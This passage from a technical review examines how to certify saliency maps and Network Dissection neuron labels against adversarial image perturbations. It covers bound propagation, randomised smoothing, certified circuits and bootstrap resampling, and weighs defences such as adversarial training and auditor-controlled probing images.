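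At the point (0.52, 0.50), the earlier two-pixel score, g = 3x₂ + 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has x₁ − x₂ = 0.02. With a budget of 0.005, x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.01 and 0.03, so the ReLU is always on and the map is (3, 0) for every allowed image. With a budget of 0.02, x₁ − x₂ can be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.06, so the ReLU may be on or off, and the method can only bound each entry of the map between 0 and 3. This box contains (3, 3), which no image produces, and the reversed map (0, 3), so the method cannot rule out an attack that produces the reversed map.

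To rule out a targeted attack, Wicker and colleagues find which map in the box is closest to the attacker's target. If even that map is too far away to count as a success, no allowed perturbation can succeed. For an untargeted attack, they check the map in the box that is farthest from the original. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as four forward passes through the network.

Ordinary training gave few useful certificates, so Wicker and colleagues also trained networks to keep the box small. On handwritten digits, they certified that no possible image could make a fully connected network's explanation highlight a corner of the image. Test accuracy fell by about 2% for every 0.01 added to the training budget. They also tested medical images of 28 by 28 pixels with a budget of 0.025, or about 6/255. Accuracy fell by 3% on chest X-rays, 5% on skin conditions, and 20% in a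 further test on blood cells. On the X-rays, the ordinary network resisted attacks well but could not be certified. Either its explanations were stable and the bounds were too loose to prove it, or a better attack would have worked.

The largest networks they could handle had just over half a million parameters. They report that their method fails on VGG-16 because the approximations accumulate and make the bounds too loose to certify anything. Their backward step also doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, which many image networks use. A neuron's label depends only on the forward pass, so certifying it wouldn't require the backward step, but the bounds would still be too loose for a network as large as VGG-16.

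Dombrowski and colleagues proved an upper bound on the Hessian, which limits how fast a heat map can change. The bound depends on the sizes of the network's weights and the curvature of its activation functions. To make heat maps more stable, they trained networks with smaller weights and smoother activation functions, and also penalised the Hessian directly. However, the bound multiplies the norms of the weights across layers, so it can become very large in a deep network. Wicker and colleagues object that testing such defences only against known attacks can't rule out a stronger attack.

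### Certificates from random sampling

Randomised smoothing, described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class. If that class wins by a wide margin, a small change to the image can't change the result. The method doesn't trace bounds through the layers, and it works with networks of any size. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends it to the individual pixels of a heat map.

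These certificates cover perturbations up to a given L2 norm, but the attack on neuron labels changes many pixels slightly. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by 2/255, the attack's smallest tested budget, gives an L2 norm of about 3.0, so a certificate would need at least that radius to cover the attack. The certificate would also apply only to the smoothed network, not the original.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a whole dataset in *Certified Circuits*. They certify which neurons belong to a circuit when someone adds, removes or replaces some of the images used to find it. In their vision experiments, they delete each image with probability 0.6, look for the circuit with the remaining images, and repeat this 1,000 times. A neuron enters the certified circuit if they are confident that it would appear in more than 95% of such runs.

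A replaced image is missing from 60% of the runs, so it can affect at most 40% of them. The neuron must still appear in more than 55%, which is a majority. In general, if each image is deleted with probability p, then r replaced images are all missing with probability p^r. A neuron that appeared in a fraction τ of the runs keeps its majority if τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2, which gives

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ)/log p

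For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Anani and colleagues state that the decision about the neuron itself stays the same, which seems too strong. Suppose a neuron appears in every run unless one particular image is present. Adding that image lowers the neuron's share of runs from 100% to 60%, below the required 95%, so the method would no longer include the neuron.

An auditor could certify labels in this way by running Network Dissection on many random subsets and taking the most common label. The certificate would cover any change to a replaced image, visible or not. But the attack on unit 191 altered 2,532 images. Even if every run agreed, covering that many changes would require subsets averaging about 17 of Broden's 63,296 images, and labels based on so few images would be unlikely to agree. Anani and colleagues report certificates for up to 59 changes, using larger datasets than in their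 main vision experiments.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead certify circuits against changes to pixels. They give the same image to the circuit and the full network, and a verifier checks whether the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every image in a continuous region. Their basic algorithm starts with the full network and removes components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the remaining circuit passes this check. The certificate covers what the circuit computes, not the labels given to its neurons. According to Anani and colleagues, this approach is restricted to small models and datasets.

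### A sufficient condition for Network Dissection

The following condition is derived here from the definition of Network Dissection and is not a published result. Let κ be an upper bound on how much any of the neuron's activations can change within the attacker's budget. Bound propagation can provide such a bound.

Stretching an activation map to image size takes weighted averages, so the stretched values also move by at most κ. The threshold T moves by at most κ too. If every activation rose by exactly κ, the threshold would rise by κ, and smaller increases can't raise it further. The same holds in the other direction. The gap between a pixel's activation and the threshold therefore changes by at most 2κ:

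activation ≥ T + 2κ: the pixel stays in the mask
activation < T − 2κ: the pixel stays out of the mask

Only the pixels in between can enter or leave. Now let m be the size of the mask, L the area of a concept and o their overlap, all in pixels. Then

IoU = o/(m + L − o)

If m and L are fixed, the IoU rises with the overlap. To find the lowest possible IoU of the source concept, count only the pixels that are certain to stay in the mask. To find the highest possible IoU of a rival, count every pixel that could be in it. The label cannot change if

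lowest IoU(source) > highest IoU(c) for every other concept c

In the earlier example, the mask has 500 pixels, "bus" covers 2,000 pixels and "bed" covers 1,500. The mask overlaps "bus" in 300 pixels and "bed" in 100. Suppose that, at one budget, 60 bus pixels could leave the mask and 70 bed pixels could enter it. At a larger budget, 80 bus pixels could leave and 90 bed pixels could enter.

| Budget | Lowest overlap, "bus" | Highest overlap, "bed" | Lowest IoU, "bus" | Highest IoU, "bed" | Certified? |
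|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 240 | 170 | 0.106 | 0.093 | Yes, if no other concept can exceed 0.106 |
| Larger | 220 | 190 | 0.096 | 0.105 | No |

The smallest label-changing perturbation must then exceed the smaller budget. The label might still be stable at the larger budget, because the calculation moves every uncertain pixel in the worst direction, and a real perturbation may not be able to move them all that way at once.

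In practice, the mask's size can change. Stretching the maps can alter it slightly, and Bau and colleagues count only images with labels in the concept's category, so mask pixels can move into or out of the counted images. To allow for this, a certificate would use the largest possible mask for the source's lowest IoU and the smallest possible mask for each rival's highest. It could also be somewhat more precise about images that the attacker can't alter, because their activations stay the same and only pixels within κ of the threshold can enter or leave the mask.

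The comparison would be quick, since Broden has only about 1,200 concepts, but finding a small enough κ is difficult. With interval bounds, a layer can widen the range by a factor equal to the sum of a filter's absolute weights. If this factor were 3 in every layer, a range of ±2/255 would grow to about ±12,500 after VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers. Once κ is larger than the spread of activations, every pixel is uncertain. The lowest overlap for "bus" is then 0, while "bed" could fill the entire mask, so the condition cannot rule out a change in the explanation.

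Linear bounds would be tighter, but probably not by enough. For classification on ImageNet, *FAME* (2026) notes that even robustly trained networks may have provably safe regions of only a few pixels. Early layers are a more realistic place to start. In conv1_2, the second layer, about 45% of the tested labels survived the attack at 6/255, and a certificate could show which of those no perturbation of that size can change. Training a network for tight bounds would also help, but an auditor has to assess the network the developer supplies.

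### What resampling can guarantee

Yan and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee for neuron labels, but it concerns how much a label depends on the random choice of probing images, not on small perturbations. Their Bootstrap Explanation method labels the neuron on 100 resampled copies of the dataset and reports a set of labels. It starts with the most common label and adds the next most common until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If the results were "bus" 80 times, "truck" 12 times, "car" 5 times and "van" 3 times, the set would contain "bus", "truck" and "car".

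Their theorem gives a lower limit on the chance that this set S contains the true concept c*:

P(c* in S) ≥ Σ from i = 0 to K − k − 1 of (K choose i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(K − i)

K is the number of runs, k is the number whose label is in S, and p is the chance that a single run gives the wrong label. The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than K − k wrong runs. For K = 100 and k = 95, this means at most four, which has a probability of 99.7% if p is 0.01 but only 44% if p is 0.05. (The last line of the proof swaps p and 1 − p, which would make the guarantee almost worthless for a reliable method, so the theorem's main statement is presumably the intended one.)

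The theorem assumes that c* is among the candidates and that its true similarity exceeds every other concept's by at least Δ. The value of p then depends on Δ and the number of images. For IoU with 1,198 concepts and a lead of 0.083, as "bus" has over "bed" in the example, bringing p down to 0.01 under Yan and colleagues' formula requires about 3,600 images that show the concept or activate the neuron. Halving the lead would quadruple the number of images required.

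The formula also treats the runs as independent, although they all draw from the same original images. If those images are unrepresentative, all 100 runs can be wrong together.

An attack makes this problem much worse. The theory assumes that the probing images are a random sample from the distribution the auditor cares about, but an attacker chooses the changes to mislead. Resampling doesn't remove the altered images. For unit 191, a resampled copy of the altered dataset would contain about 2,532 of them on average, counting repeats, which is as many as the altered dataset contains. Most copies would therefore probably give the false label "bed", and the method would report it with high confidence.

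Resampling is more useful on images that the auditor trusts, because it shows how much disagreement to expect without an attack. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection's most common label appeared in 79.2% of runs on average, compared with 66.9% for CLIP-Dissect. On ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, the figures were 27.8% and 53.7%, so a changed label there would be weak evidence of tampering. If "bus" appears in nearly every run on trusted images and the developer's images give "bed", the auditor has a good reason to investigate. In one test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added only about 30% to the computing time, because the network processes each image just once.

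### Which defences help?

Srivastava and colleagues tested adversarial training as a defence. They attacked the third group of layers in a ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 2/255:

| Attack budget | Labels changed, standard network | Labels changed, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75.3% | 41.2% |
| 4/255 | 98.6% | 76.0% |
| 6/255 | 98.6% | 88.0% |

The training helped most at the perturbation budget it used, and much less at 6/255. One likely reason is that it protects the network's final predictions, while the attack targets activations inside the network. The 58.8% of labels that did not change at 2/255 are not certified, since a stronger attack might change them. A developer who wants to mislead an auditor also has no reason to train the network this way.

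Secrecy is a weaker defence, and so is checking accuracy. Hiding the concept masks and the similarity function mainly forces an outsider to use a larger perturbation budget, and it doesn't hinder a developer who already has the masks. An accuracy check can easily miss an attack that alters only a few per cent of the images.

Controlling where the probing images come from is the most promising defence, because it removes the attacker's access to them. If no public dataset such as Broden is suitable, the auditor can collect images independently and choose them after the developer has handed over the network. A segmentation model can supply the concept masks. In medicine, a hospital with no stake in the result could hold back some of its scans for the audit. This defence fails if the developer has altered the network's weights, as Nanfack and colleagues did, because the network then gives misleading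 activations on genuine images.
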